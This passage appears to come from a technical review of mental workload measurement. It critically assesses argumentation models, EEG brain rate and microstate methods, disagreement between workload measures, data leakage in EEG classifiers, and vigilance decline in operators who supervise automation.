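In the thesis, Longo tested the method on people using websites. He first rewrote NASA-TLX and the Workload Profile as sets of arguments, and the scores correlated almost perfectly with those of the original questionnaires. He then wrote a new set of arguments that was more sensitive and more diagnostic than either questionnaire, and its scores correlated better with the time people took. The journal version, *A defeasible reasoning framework for human mental workload representation and assessment* (Longo, 2015), reports the same advantages. *Representing and inferring mental workload via defeasible reasoning* (Rizzo and Longo, 2017) found that the rewritten questionnaires stayed about as valid as the originals even with less information.

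The near-perfect correlations are reassuring because they show that arguments can reproduce a questionnaire, but the better test is whether new arguments improve on it. Longo and colleagues ran this test in 2020 with 231 university students in research methods classes. The classes covered four topics and used three teaching styles: a lecture with slides, a shorter video, and the video followed by group work. Afterwards the students filled in NASA-TLX and gave a single rating of their overall workload.

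The researchers wrote three sets of rules of increasing complexity. From these they built six argument models and 18 models that used fuzzy reasoning, in which rules can be partly true. The main difference lies in what happens to a rule when an exception applies. In the argument models, a successful attack removes its target completely. In the fuzzy models, it only weakens it:

new truth of a rule = the smaller of (its old truth) and (1 − truth of the exception).

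If the rule "low mental demand means underload" has a truth value of 0.8 and the exception "effort was high" has a truth value of 0.6, the exception lowers the rule's truth value to 0.4.

The models' scores correlated with NASA-TLX at about 0.3 to 0.8 and with the students' overall ratings at about 0.3 to 0.5. The argument models generally did better than the fuzzy ones, especially with the most complex rules. They correlated with the overall ratings about as strongly as NASA-TLX did, and their squared errors were lower than those of the fuzzy models and often lower than those of NASA-TLX.

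This result is weaker than it may seem. All the models used the students' NASA-TLX answers as inputs, so some correlation with NASA-TLX was almost guaranteed. The same students gave the overall rating right after the questionnaire, and people tend to answer consistently, so some correlation with that rating was also likely. The argument models' lower squared error may have come partly from giving higher scores, because they ranked the students no better than NASA-TLX did. NASA-TLX scores averaged 46.8 and the overall ratings 53.8, so adding 7 points to every NASA-TLX score would have cut its squared error by about 48 without any reasoning about conflicts.

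In the most complex set of rules, as printed, both high and low frustration are evidence of underload. This is either a misprint or the expert's unusual view. A reader can spot such a problem in the rules, but it would be much harder to find in a neural network with over a million parameters.

Rizzo and Longo (2020), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Inferential Capacity of Defeasible Argumentation*, again used three sets of expert rules and added expert systems to the comparison. Expert systems are programs that apply an expert's if-then rules and settle conflicts by simple means, such as giving each rule a priority. The argument models' scores varied less across rules and settings than those of the expert systems and fuzzy models. This stability is useful when the choice of settings is somewhat arbitrary, but it doesn't imply accuracy, since a model that gave everyone a score of 50 would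 be perfectly stable.

The rewritten questionnaires and all 24 models in the student study used only questionnaire answers, not physiological signals. But defeasible reasoning suits physiological signals well. A designer could write a rule that a fast heartbeat suggests overload, and a second rule that undercuts the first if the operator has just climbed the stairs. For the electricity dispatcher whose theta stayed high after a line failure, time on duty could undercut the argument from theta to workload. Researchers would still need to show that such rules improve on the raw signals.

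### Brain rate

In *Modeling cognitive load as a self-supervised brain rate with electroencephalography*, Longo took nearly the opposite approach. He argued that after 50 years of writing models by hand, researchers had many that they could not compare, and that a model should learn from the data. Most neural networks for workload still need labels such as "low" and "high", which each laboratory defines in its own way. Longo avoided this problem through self-supervision, in which a program calculates the network's target from the recording itself.

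The target is the brain rate, which is meant to be the average frequency of the EEG, with each band counting in proportion to its strength:

brain rate = sum of (middle frequency of each band × its strength) ÷ sum of the strengths.

Longo used five bands with middle frequencies of 2.25 Hz (delta), 6 Hz (theta), 10 Hz (alpha), 21 Hz (beta) and 37.5 Hz (gamma). Suppose that their strengths at one electrode are 10, 6, 8, 3 and 1. The brain rate is then

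(22.5 + 36 + 80 + 63 + 37.5) ÷ 28 = 239 ÷ 28 ≈ 8.5 Hz.

Longo treats it as a general sign of mental activation, much as heart rate is a sign of bodily activation. He also simplifies his definition of workload to the brain's activation at a given moment, which removes the operator's characteristics, the surroundings, effort and attention from the model.

The brain rate may not rise with workload. Under load, theta usually rises and alpha falls. If theta goes from 6 to 9 in the example and alpha from 8 to 5, the brain rate drops to 227/28, or about 8.1 Hz, because strength has moved from a faster band to a slower one. The index would fall as the task got harder, unless beta or gamma rose enough to compensate. Gamma has the largest weight, and tense muscles add to the gamma signal.

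The paper's formula also differs from a true average because it divides each band's strength by the average strength of the whole spectrum, then adds up the results for all bands and electrodes. For the first set of figures, this gives about 66 Hz at a single electrode, although the recordings contained nothing above 45 Hz. With the higher theta and lower alpha, it gives about 63 Hz. If beta then rises from 3 to 4, the true average recovers, but the formula's result falls again, to 62 Hz.

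### From scalp maps to a prediction

Longo used an existing dataset, DEAP, in which 32 people each watched 40 one-minute clips of music videos while 32 electrodes recorded their EEG. He cut each recording into 2-second windows, starting a new one every 125 milliseconds, and processed them as follows:

1. A Fourier transform gives the average strength of each of the five bands at each electrode.
2. A projection flattens the positions of the electrodes onto a plane, as a mapmaker flattens the globe. Interpolation fills the gaps between them to make an image of 32 × 32 pixels.
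3. Each window now has five images, one for each band, stacked like the colour layers of a photograph. A sequence of windows forms what Longo calls an "EEG movie".
4. A convolutional network goes through each stack. It slides small filters of 3 × 3 pixels across the images to pick out local patterns, and later layers combine these into larger ones.
5. A recurrent network takes the results from seven windows in order. It is of a type called long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries information forward from one window to the next.
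6. The final layers combine the outputs into one number, the predicted brain rate of the eighth window.

The whole network has 1.62 million parameters. Longo trained a separate model for each person on 28 of the videos, used six more to decide when to stop training, and tested the model on the last six. Keeping all the windows from a video in the same set was sensible, because neighbouring windows are nearly identical.

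On the test videos, the convolutional network alone was off by 11.1 percent on average. Adding the recurrent part reduced the error to about 10.8 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the correlation between predicted and actual brain rate rose from 0.5 to 0.7, and the predicted peaks lined up better in time.

Longo also trained models on three, five, seven or nine people at once, and these models had similar or slightly lower errors. He suggests that some activation patterns may be common to everyone, but notes that this needs further study. The models were tested on different videos from the same people they were trained on, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would work for someone new.

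### Whether the network measured workload

The task was easier than it sounds because the windows overlapped. Each 2-second window started 125 milliseconds after the one before, so the eighth shared 1.875 seconds with the seventh, and about 94 percent of the data to be predicted was already in the network's input. The seven input windows together covered only 2.75 seconds of brain activity, not the 14 seconds Longo describes.

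The input images also show the strength of every band at every electrode, which is nearly all the information needed to calculate the brain rate directly. A fair baseline would calculate the brain rate of the seventh window and predict the same value for the eighth. This would have been easy to add, but the paper includes no simple baseline and compares only the networks with and without the recurrent part. The baseline could well have outperformed the network. In a running average of unrelated readings, a 94 percent overlap alone makes neighbouring values correlate at about 0.94, well above the network's 0.7. The brain rate is not a plain running average, so the exact figure would differ.

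Even a perfect prediction would show only that the network had learned to calculate the brain rate. To show that the brain rate measures workload, researchers would have to vary how hard people work and check whether the brain rate changes too. The people in the dataset only watched music videos. Longo assumed that their mental activity varied as they watched, which is likely, but nobody knows which moments were demanding. A clip could change the brain rate because it was exciting, dull or familiar, or because it made someone clench their jaw.

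Longo acknowledges that such experiments need task conditions and leaves them outside the scope of his study. He suggests comparing the brain rate with the theta/alpha ratio later. Training without labels is a reasonable response to the disagreement over what counts as high workload, but it only postpones the problem, because someone still has to check the finished index against tasks, ratings or performance.

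### Microstates

Longo thought his network might have learned stable patterns of brain activity similar to microstates. A microstate is a pattern of voltage across the scalp that lasts roughly 60 to 120 milliseconds before another replaces it. The comparison is loose, because each of his 2-second windows could hold about 17 to 33 microstates. His laboratory has since studied microstates directly.

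Modified K-Means, the standard method for finding EEG microstates, starts from the moments when the scalp field is strongest (the peaks of global field power). It sorts the voltage maps from these moments into a few groups of similar shape, often four, and treats maps that differ only by reversed signs as the same. It then labels each moment of the recording with the group it matches best. Researchers can measure how long each state lasts and track which one follows which, but each moment gets only one label, even when its map falls between two states.

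Faremi, Visentin and Longo (2026) replaced this sorting with a neural network in *Interpretable EEG Microstate Discovery via Variational Deep Embedding*. The network's encoder compresses a 40 × 40 pixel map of the scalp into a short list of numbers, and its decoder redraws the map from that list. During training, the network also groups the lists into clusters, and it gives each map a probability of belonging to each cluster. A researcher can pass a cluster's centre through the decoder to see the scalp pattern it represents.

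The researchers tried 486 versions of the network on EEG from ten people resting with their eyes closed. With four states, the best version accounted for 73 percent of the variation in the scalp field. Small networks with four convolutional layers did best throughout. The four clusters scored only 0.23 for separation, on a scale where 1 is perfect, although the researchers describe them as well separated. In the one participant whose maps they show in detail, some pairs of states correlated as highly as 0.92, so the network may have split one pattern in two.

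A later, larger study, *Interpretable EEG Microstates* (Faremi, Visentin and Longo, 2026), compared the network with Modified K-Means in 203 people, again at rest with their eyes closed, using between 3 and 20 states. The two methods found similar maps, with an average correlation of 0.83. Modified K-Means accounted for 61 percent of the variation and the network for 55 percent, partly because the network's maps lose detail when a program converts them from pixels back to electrodes. After a correction applied to both methods, the figures were 82 and 80 percent.

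The new method's supposed advantage is what it reveals about timing. When the researchers ignored how long each state lasted and looked only at the order, the network's sequences were more repetitive than those from Modified K-Means (0.34 against 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1). But on average, neither method's sequences were clearly more orderly than a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before.

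The compressed lists of numbers were far more orderly than chance in all 203 people. Faremi and colleagues conclude that reducing the lists to labels discards information about timing. They caution that the order is a property of the model and may not correspond to any identifiable brain process. The raw EEG was also much more orderly than chance, so the network may have preserved a pattern already in the signal.

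Neither study tested workload. Participants did no task, so there were no easy and hard conditions to compare and no ratings or performance scores to predict. People resting with their eyes closed are also poor substitutes for people watching a control panel, because closing the eyes strengthens alpha activity.

In the larger study, microstates lasted 145 milliseconds on average in the alpha band and 104 in the beta band, and the researchers warn that ordinary microstate measurements are biased towards the alpha band. Two groups with different amounts of alpha could therefore appear to have microstates of different lengths even if the underlying brain activity were the same. Researchers who find longer or shorter microstates under high workload will need to check whether microstate length adds anything to a simple measurement of alpha power.

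## Why measures disagree and trained models fail on new people and tasks

Researchers can check a new workload index by comparing it with existing measures, but those measures often disagree with each other. This disagreement also makes it harder to train a computer model to recognise workload, because the model learns from examples labelled using such measures.

### How far workload measures agree

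In *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (2015), Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues had 150 people operate a simulated unmanned ground vehicle in four scenarios. Participants looked for threatening people, changes in the scene, or both at once, and rated their workload. The researchers recorded EEG, heartbeats, prefrontal blood oxygen and eye movements, and used ultrasound to measure the speed of blood flow in the brain.

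Several measures responded to different differences between the scenarios. The theta/alpha ratio and the time the eyes rested on one point distinguished doing one task from doing two. In *Workload Is Multidimensional, Not Unitary*, Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) also report that heart rate variability, theta power and prefrontal oxygen distinguished the two single tasks from each other. These three measures barely changed when people had to do both tasks, although workload ratings rose substantially.

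If one underlying state drove all these measures, people who scored high on one would tend to score high on the others. The researchers used factor analysis to look for this pattern and found no general workload factor. Correlations between ratings and physiological measures were hardly above chance. Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues (2014) had already reported in *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* that each factor they found belonged to a single response system, such as the heart or the eyes.

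Two measures can both respond to demand and still be unrelated across people. Suppose that as a task gets harder, one operator's theta rises from 4 to 5 and her workload rating from 60 to 80, while a colleague's theta rises from 8 to 9 and his rating from 30 to 50. The colleague has more theta but gives lower ratings.

A monitor compares an operator with their own earlier readings, so correlations across people may understate how well it could work. When Matthews and colleagues analysed how each person changed from low to high workload, the changes in heart rate variability and frontal blood oxygen were correlated, which suggested a common effort factor. This result is more encouraging, but it covers only two of the measures.

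### Associations, insensitivities and dissociations

*A Case for a Measurement of Incremental Workload* (Vogl, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) describes a scheme that Hancock and Matthews proposed in 2019 for classifying results from workload measures. Measures show an association when they move in the same direction and a dissociation when they move in different directions. A measure shows an insensitivity when it stays flat although demand has changed.

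Self-report, performance and physiology can each indicate higher workload, lower workload or no change, which gives 27 possible combinations. All three indicate the same change in only two of them. In 12, at least two measures indicate opposite changes. In another 12, one or two measures indicate no change, but none indicate opposite changes. In the last, all three indicate no change. The 27 combinations are not equally likely, and some mismatches are harmless. For example, one would expect steady performance with rising effort from an operator who is coping.

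Other conflicts are harder to explain. In an experiment that Matthews and colleagues describe in their chapter on multidimensional workload, 81 people worked in a simulated nuclear control room. They checked that controls were in the right position, watched gauges for changes, and operated the controls. Workload ratings and prefrontal oxygen were highest for watching the gauges, but EEG suggested that this was the easiest task, since alpha was highest and beta lowest. Heart rate and the speed of blood flow in the left side of the brain were highest during checking. An engineer could therefore justify automating either watching or checking, depending on the measure used.

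In another experiment, heart rate variability rose when people controlled six simulated aircraft instead of two, although it usually falls as workload increases. Participants may have been working to control their emotions, but the researchers proposed this explanation only after seeing the result.

Ratings and performance can also disagree. *Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?* (Yeh and Wickens, 1984) reports three experiments in which ratings depended more on how many tasks people were doing, while performance was more sensitive to competition for the same resources. Two tasks that both require reading might therefore harm performance more than three tasks with little overlap, even if the operator rates the three as harder. Similarly, a controller who tries harder may perform better but report a higher workload.

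*What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) compared NASA-TLX scores with ten measures of performance, using samples of 101 to 342 people. Higher workload scores went with worse performance on only four of the ten. The strongest correlation was −0.35, so the scores accounted for at most about 12 percent of the differences in performance between people. Participants' ratings of how well they had done correlated more strongly with performance, at up to −0.50. Those ratings count toward the NASA-TLX total, so part of the link between workload scores and performance may come from people knowing when they have done badly.

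### One combined score or several

The meaning of a combined score depends on why the measures disagree. If they disagree because the sensors are noisy, averaging should help. Suppose four measures each reflect workload and random noise in equal parts. Any two of them then correlate at 0.5, a single measure correlates with true workload at 0.71, and the average of all four correlates with it at 0.89. But if the four measures have nothing in common, their average correlates at 0.5 with each of them and doesn't measure anything in particular.

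In the 150-person study, each measure gave consistent readings when taken repeatedly from the same person, so random noise is not the main problem. Consistent readings can still be a poor measure of workload. For example, a thick skull weakens the EEG signal in every recording. People may also differ in which signal responds to workload, with one person's heartbeat changing and another's theta activity. If so, a combined score would need different weights for each operator.

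The measures may also disagree because they capture different stages of the same episode. When a power line fails, the dispatcher's heart may respond within seconds, but performance may slip much later, and the dispatcher rates the workload only at the end. A score that averages everything from the same minute would mix early signs with late ones, so modeling the sequence would make more sense. But delays of a few seconds cannot easily explain why the measures conflicted over whole tasks in the nuclear control room.

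The remaining explanation, which fits the 2015 results best, is that "workload" covers several states that often occur together, such as effort, arousal and distress. Two operators with the same combined score could therefore need different help, so a designer should keep the measures separate or combine them to predict one specific outcome. In the ground-vehicle experiment, seven measures together accounted for 40 percent of the differences in how well people detected changes. Adding physiological measures to self-reports explained 8 more percentage points, and adding self-reports to physiological measures explained 20 more. The researchers calculated these figures on the same people they used to fit the model, so predictions for new people would probably be worse.

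Matthews, De Winter and Hancock consider this kind of practical prediction legitimate even without an agreed theory of workload. But the resulting score is a forecast of missed changes, and researchers would have to show separately that it predicts anything else.

### Choosing the labels

Most models are trained for a more general purpose, sorting stretches of EEG into levels of workload. *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types* (Pušica, Mijović and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 83 such studies. The vast majority labelled the EEG by the difficulty the experimenter had set.

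Labelling workload by task difficulty is convenient, but it gives a novice, an expert and a participant who has given up the same label. Pušica and colleagues leave overload out of their comparison because, they argue, nobody can tell how hard people are working once they stop meeting the task's requirements. Excluding these cases makes the data cleaner, but a monitor meant to catch overload has to recognise them.

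A model can also label workload correctly by detecting something other than workload. In one experiment with MATB, a set of flight-like tasks, only the hardest level included radio messages, so a model could have identified that level by detecting that people were listening to speech. Pušica and colleagues recommend keeping the same sub-tasks at every level and changing only how often events occur.

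Accuracy tends to be modest under this rule. To compare models with different numbers of levels, the review uses Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy:

kappa = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance).

The table gives some of the review's best results from models tested on people or sessions not in the training data. The table's kappa values assume that all workload levels were equally common.

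| Task | Source of labels | Levels | Chance | Accuracy | Kappa | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising letters | Difficulty | 4 | 25% | 98.2% | 0.98 | People |
| Naming colours (Stroop) | Difficulty | 5 | 20% | 96% | 0.95 | People |
| MATB | Difficulty | 2 | 50% | 76% | 0.52 | People |
| MATB, including rest | Difficulty | 4 | 25% | 66.2% | 0.55 | Sessions |
| Air traffic management | Difficulty | 4 | 25% | 55% | 0.40 | People |
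| Multitasking test | Own rating | 3 | 33% | 94.4% | 0.92 | People |
| Simulated driving | Professional's rating | 2 | 50% | 86% | 0.72 | People |

Pušica and colleagues conclude from such figures that models do worse on multitasking than on single tasks when the labels come from task difficulty, and that labels from ratings look more promising. The first conclusion is plausible, particularly since the air traffic model could not tell the two busiest levels apart. But the comparison rests on the best result in each category, so a single lucky or flawed study can decide it. The 98.2 percent result came from only 13 people, and it is unclear whether the EEG features behind the Stroop result were chosen without using the test participants' data.

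The evidence for using ratings as labels is weaker. The 94.4 percent result came from the 48-person dataset that Raufi and Longo used, so this model may also have been partly distinguishing rest from task. Another team's model reached only 66.8 percent on the same three classes. In the driving study, a professional rated the drivers' workload, so the results don't show that a driver's own experience makes a better label.

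Large differences between workload levels also raise accuracy. One MATB study reached 92 percent, but events were 24 times as frequent in its hard condition as in its easy one, and the model needed three and a half minutes of EEG for each decision.

### How test data leak into training

After labelling the data, researchers train the model on part of it and test it on the rest. How they divide the data can matter more than which model they use. Suppose a participant does an easy task from 10:00 to 10:05 and a hard one from 10:05 to 10:10. If the researchers cut the recording into 300 two-second windows and pick the test windows at random, nearly every test window will have close neighbours in the training data.

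Over those ten minutes the electrode gel may dry, and the participant may slump or get drowsy. The second five minutes are labeled "hard", so a model can score well by recognizing their slightly noisier signals, without detecting workload. Pušica and colleagues found that 37 percent of the studies they reviewed split their data at random.

Leakage can take another form in the 48-person dataset, where each person gave one rating for rest and one for the task. If windows from the same person appear in both training and test data, the model can identify the person from their EEG and output the rating it learned for them. In the study that reached 66.8 percent on new people, the same kind of model scored 99 percent when trained and tested within each person.

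Schroeder measured the effect of the split directly, in work that also appeared as a journal article, Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*. He took n-back recordings from three experiments and trained four kinds of model to tell two levels apart, so guessing would be right half the time. The windows did not overlap. For the model most prone to leakage, which searches the training data for the mixtures of electrodes that best separate the levels, average accuracy was:

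- 65.9 percent when it trained on the first set of blocks and was tested on later ones;
- 69.8 percent when he held out one set at a time, even if some training data came from later in the experiment;
- 81.8 percent when he cut the recording into ten consecutive pieces, so that parts of the same block could fall on both sides;
- 85.2 percent when he shuffled the windows first.

The simplest of the four models rose only from 59.4 to 66 percent. Leakage therefore exaggerates accuracy and can also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. The electrode-mixing model was clearly the most accurate when the split ignored the blocks, but a simpler method beat it on the harder comparisons under the strictest test. More training data doesn't explain the gap, since going from one set of training blocks to two made little difference.

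Splitting by block doesn't help if the experiment ties difficulty to time. In one of the three datasets, participants did all their blocks of the same difficulty in a row on each day. Even with the stricter splits, accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher when Schroeder used data from a single day than from all three days.

The stricter splits may slightly underestimate accuracy. White and Power (2023), in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, found that ignoring blocks overestimated accuracy, but that keeping blocks together often underestimated it. Both errors were largest for band power and a related measure of the spectrum. A workload model's true accuracy may therefore lie between the two estimates, although the strict test is the safer guide for anyone planning to rely on the model.

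A model can also score above chance by luck, especially on a small test set. With 100 independent test windows and two equally common classes, a model that only guesses will score 58 percent or more about one time in 15. Lucky scores are even more common in practice because neighbouring windows resemble each other. In Schroeder's strictest test, models often failed to beat a chance level adjusted for the amount of data.

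Demirezen, Taşkaya Temizel and Brouwer (2024), in *Reproducible machine learning research in mental workload classification using EEG*, wrote a checklist for such studies and applied it to the literature. They found shortcomings in how researchers reported performance on unseen data and shared data and code. Pušica and colleagues report that 73 percent of the studies they reviewed used their own datasets, which makes it hard to compare models.

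Demirezen and colleagues distinguish between repeating an analysis with the same code and data and getting similar results from new data. Only checking the result against new data would expose most leaks, because rerunning a leaky analysis with the same code and data gives the same inflated score.

### New people, days and tasks

Testing a model only on people it wasn't trained on removes the most obvious data leaks, but it also makes the problem harder. People differ in brain shape, skull thickness and how they approach a task. If one participant remembers letters by repeating them silently and another by picturing them, the same load may produce different patterns of brain activity. Recordings from the same person also vary between days, because the electrodes sit in slightly different places and the person may have slept worse.

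In one MATB study, participants did the task while exercising. A model tested on new people separated two workload levels with 70.8 percent accuracy for those on a treadmill but only 56.7 percent for those on a stationary bike, compared with 50 percent by chance. The study doesn't show why cycling was worse, but a model that works for one group may do little better than chance for another group doing the same mental task.

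Trained models usually do even worse on a new task than on a new person. Pušica and colleagues describe a study of three fairly similar memory tasks in which models were 86 to 89 percent accurate on the task they were trained on but worse than chance on the others. Accuracy below chance suggests that the pattern the models had learned was reversed in the new tasks. This could happen with alpha, which falls with load in some tasks and rises in others. In another study, a model trained on a version of the n-back task gave predictions in a flight simulator that were unrelated to the flight's difficulty.

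Some models have transferred well between tasks. One reached 89 percent accuracy across an n-back task and an arithmetic task, but the arithmetic also relied on memory, and participants rated the levels of the two tasks as about equally demanding. Another reached 94 percent on a similar pair, but the easy and hard levels were very far apart. In a third study, accuracy was 81.3 percent on three levels, where chance is 33 percent, but all four tasks were versions of the n-back. A training task is unlikely to match real control-room work that closely.

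Schroeder's models, however, distinguished the easiest and hardest levels of MATB in new people with 89.3 percent accuracy using a seven-electrode wearable headset, the same as models trained on each person's own data. Accuracy again dropped for neighbouring levels, to 68.8 percent for MATB and 55.7 percent for the n-back task.

These people were not entirely new, however, because each had first done every level of the task once. Schroeder used recordings of those runs to rescale the signals, find the most similar third of the other participants, and tune the model. He also chose the combination of features, model and timing that gave the best test results, so the published figures are somewhat optimistic.

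The 89.3 percent figure also depended on taking a majority vote of the model's predictions over 41 seconds. Voting helps when errors are independent. For example, if each prediction is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 21 will be right about 83 percent of the time. Voting brought no clear improvement for new people when the model had to distinguish neighbouring levels, probably because it was repeating the same mistakes, which a longer wait would not correct.

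### Adding blood oxygen to EEG

Adding a second kind of sensor could correct some of these mistakes. Schroeder tested this in another experiment with 14 people who wore 32 EEG electrodes and fNIRS sensors over the front and upper back of the head. He trained two models on EEG and two on fNIRS, then a fifth that learned how much weight to give each of the four for a particular person.

For new people, again after one round of calibration, the combined model separated the easiest and hardest levels of MATB with 76.4 percent accuracy. Chance was 50 percent in every comparison. The better EEG model was about 3 percentage points behind the combined model, and the fNIRS models were 15 and 17 points behind. Voting over 30 seconds raised the combined model's accuracy to 86.7 percent. For neighbouring levels, its accuracy was 60.7 percent, only about a point better than EEG alone.

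The n-back results were worse. The combined model reached 61.4 percent on the levels furthest apart and 58.8 percent on neighbouring levels, where one of the EEG models alone did better. The fNIRS models did worse than the German cockpit study might suggest, but each of their classifications used at most 20 seconds of one person's data, while that study compared group averages.

Combining sensors mainly improved consistency. No single model worked well for everyone, but the combined one ranked highest on average across people and conditions. Consistency could matter more in a workplace than a small gain in average accuracy, because an employer can't choose only the operators whose EEG is easy to read. But the sample was only 14 people, so one unusual participant could affect the average ranking.

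### Calibrating the model for each person

Most of these remedies depend on calibration, in which the operator provides labelled data before monitoring starts. A short session is not enough by itself. In Schroeder's comparison of train-test splits, models trained on a person's first set of blocks were 59 to 66 percent accurate on that person's later blocks. Adding a second set raised accuracy by only 2 to 4 percentage points, and none of the gains was statistically clear.

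Borrowing data from similar people reduces the amount each new operator has to provide, but operators may still have to recalibrate before every shift if their signals change from day to day. Ten minutes of calibration before each of 220 shifts comes to about 37 hours a year, not counting the time to put on the headset.

The difficulty of the task may need calibrating too. In one MATB study, researchers trained participants until they stopped improving, then increased the pace for each person until they made more errors. The resulting model identified the high level in new people with over 80 percent accuracy. This procedure makes "high" more comparable between people, but it takes far longer than a few minutes of recording.

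Realistic examples of high workload are the hardest training data to obtain. The n-back task is quick to run, but a model trained on it may not transfer to the operator's job. A simulated emergency is closer to that job, but it takes staff time and may lose its effect as operators get used to it. Relying on real emergencies would leave the model with almost no examples of high workload to learn from. When high workload is rare, most of the alarms from even a fairly accurate model can be false.

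## Signs of overload and disengagement in people who supervise automation

A person who supervises a reliable automatic system seldom has too much to do, so for most of a shift the greater danger is that their attention drifts. A model trained only to recognise high workload would miss this. Overload tends to come suddenly, when the system fails and the supervisor has to take over.

### How supervision goes wrong

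In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people spend two hours watching a clock-like hand that moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. The share of double jumps they detected fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines vigilance as the ability to monitor the surroundings and detect rare but critical events. The vigilance decrement is the decline of this ability over time.

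Mackworth's curve describes groups better than individuals, who rarely follow it closely. Detections can also fall because people become more cautious about responding. Suppose a baggage screener catches 18 of 20 threats in the first half-hour and raises 12 false alarms, then catches 14 of the next 20 with only 3 false alarms. The screener may see the images about as well as before but want more certainty before stopping a bag. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, recent studies link the decrement more consistently to this kind of caution, and to brief lapses of attention, than to a loss of perceptual sensitivity.

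Some researchers suspect that the vigilance decrement occurs largely because laboratory tasks are imposed by someone else and have no real stakes. One study provides some support for this, since radiologists reading mammograms did not become less sensitive over time. But on-road studies of automated driving found that drivers got worse at detecting critical events as the drive went on.

Mind wandering is a shift of attention to thoughts unrelated to the task. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that it becomes more frequent after only 20 minutes of supervising an automated system. Complacency, by contrast, means checking the system less because it usually works. A complacent operator may be wide awake and busy with something else. Checking less can be sensible, because checking ten thousand correct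 decisions to find one error takes a lot of time.

Either way, the operator can lose situation awareness, the understanding of what is going on and what is likely to happen next. A pilot who has lost it may hear an alarm at once but not know what the autopilot was doing when it sounded. Supervisors in this state are slow to notice that the system has failed and then have trouble taking over, as Bainbridge had warned. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Somon and colleagues link it to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Both accidents had several causes, so they show how serious the problem can be but not how common it is.

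*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, a paper on drivers who use automation, describes how a driver whose vigilance has declined becomes more vulnerable to distraction and drowsiness, and is then likely to start doing something other than driving.

### Two explanations for the loss of vigilance

Researchers have argued for decades about why vigilance declines. One side holds that watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than a person can restore them. Its supporters point out that people find long watches stressful, and that performance often falls faster when the task is harder or the person has slept badly. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes an experiment in which accuracy fell more over time when the task relied on memory for locations than when it relied on other kinds of memory.

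Other researchers blame underload. When almost nothing happens, people get bored, respond automatically and start to think about other things. People have done better with an occasional second task than without one, and they report more off-task thoughts as a watch goes on. In early versions of this theory, monotony simply lowered arousal. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that this doesn't explain why people find watching so tiring. Mind wandering explains it better, presumably because repeatedly pulling one's attention back takes effort.

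The two theories make opposite predictions, as *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* explains. A more demanding task should worsen the decline if watching drains resources, but lessen it if the problem is boredom. Experiments have found both effects. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one in which performance declined at low and high load but not at a level in between, although a later experiment did not reproduce this. Perhaps each theory is right at one end of the range, but that could explain almost any result unless researchers can say beforehand which loads count as intermediate.

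The theories should also predict different signals. If resources run out while the operator is still trying, markers of effort such as frontal theta, heart rate and pupil size should stay high or rise as detection gets worse, and the operator should need rest to recover. If the operator has lost interest, those markers should fall, possibly before any misses, and something interesting should restore attention quickly.

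Changes in alpha activity are hard to interpret. Alpha rises with time on task in many studies, but Hemmerich and colleagues note that researchers have interpreted the rise both as reduced information processing and as greater effort to stay vigilant. Higher alpha is also associated with reports of mind wandering. Blood flow in the frontal and parietal areas that control attention falls after a long watch, possibly because attentional resources are depleted or because the person is no longer using them.

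Sudden recoveries are harder to reconcile with the theory that mental fatigue comes from depleting a limited resource. In one reaction-time task, gamma activity (above 30 Hz) fell as people went on, then returned to its starting level in the last block, and their performance improved with it. A depleted resource shouldn't recover just because the task is about to end. Muscle tension is easy to mistake for gamma activity, so the improvement in performance is the stronger evidence. Offering a reward also improves performance, but only briefly. The depletion theory could still explain these recoveries if people keep some of the resource in reserve for when it matters. In one model, this reserve is glycogen stored in the brain's support cells, but the evidence for it is still limited.

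A third theory, resource control, combines parts of the other two. It holds that the amount of resources stays constant and that the mind wanders by default, but that people gradually lose the control needed to keep their resources on the task. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* tested this theory and found that vigilance and executive control declined together. However, the correlation between the two declines was fairly small, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite another study in which control did not decline.

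The evidence counts against a simple depletion account, in which people cannot do better until they rest, but it does not show that boredom explains every decline in performance. Hours on duty are therefore a poor substitute for measuring a particular operator's state.

### Engagement and arousal as separate scales

*A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* (Dehais, Lafont and colleagues, 2020) argues that limited mental resources cannot explain several common failures. People fleeing a fire may keep pushing a door that opens inwards, although pulling it takes no more capacity. A flight crew determined to land in bad weather is usually able to fly another approach, and often works harder as the landing becomes less feasible. People with a larger working memory also don't seem less likely to miss an unexpected alarm, though they should be if lack of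 capacity were the cause.

Dehais and colleagues place impaired states on two scales, engagement and arousal. Engagement is how much effort a person invests in the goals of the task, and arousal is how ready the body is to respond to events. Performance is best when both are moderate.

The biological argument centres on the prefrontal cortex, which people need to make and change plans. Its cells work best with moderate amounts of dopamine and noradrenaline. A dull, unrewarding task can leave them with too little of these chemicals, and severe stress can release too much. In both cases prefrontal activity falls. Under stress, deeper brain areas also take over and trigger well-learned responses, which are fast but suit only familiar situations.

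Mind wandering combines low engagement with low arousal. Activity falls in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, behind the upper sides of the forehead, and rises in the default mode network, a set of brain regions more active when attention turns inward. Changes in blinking and in where a person looks can provide further evidence of mind wandering.

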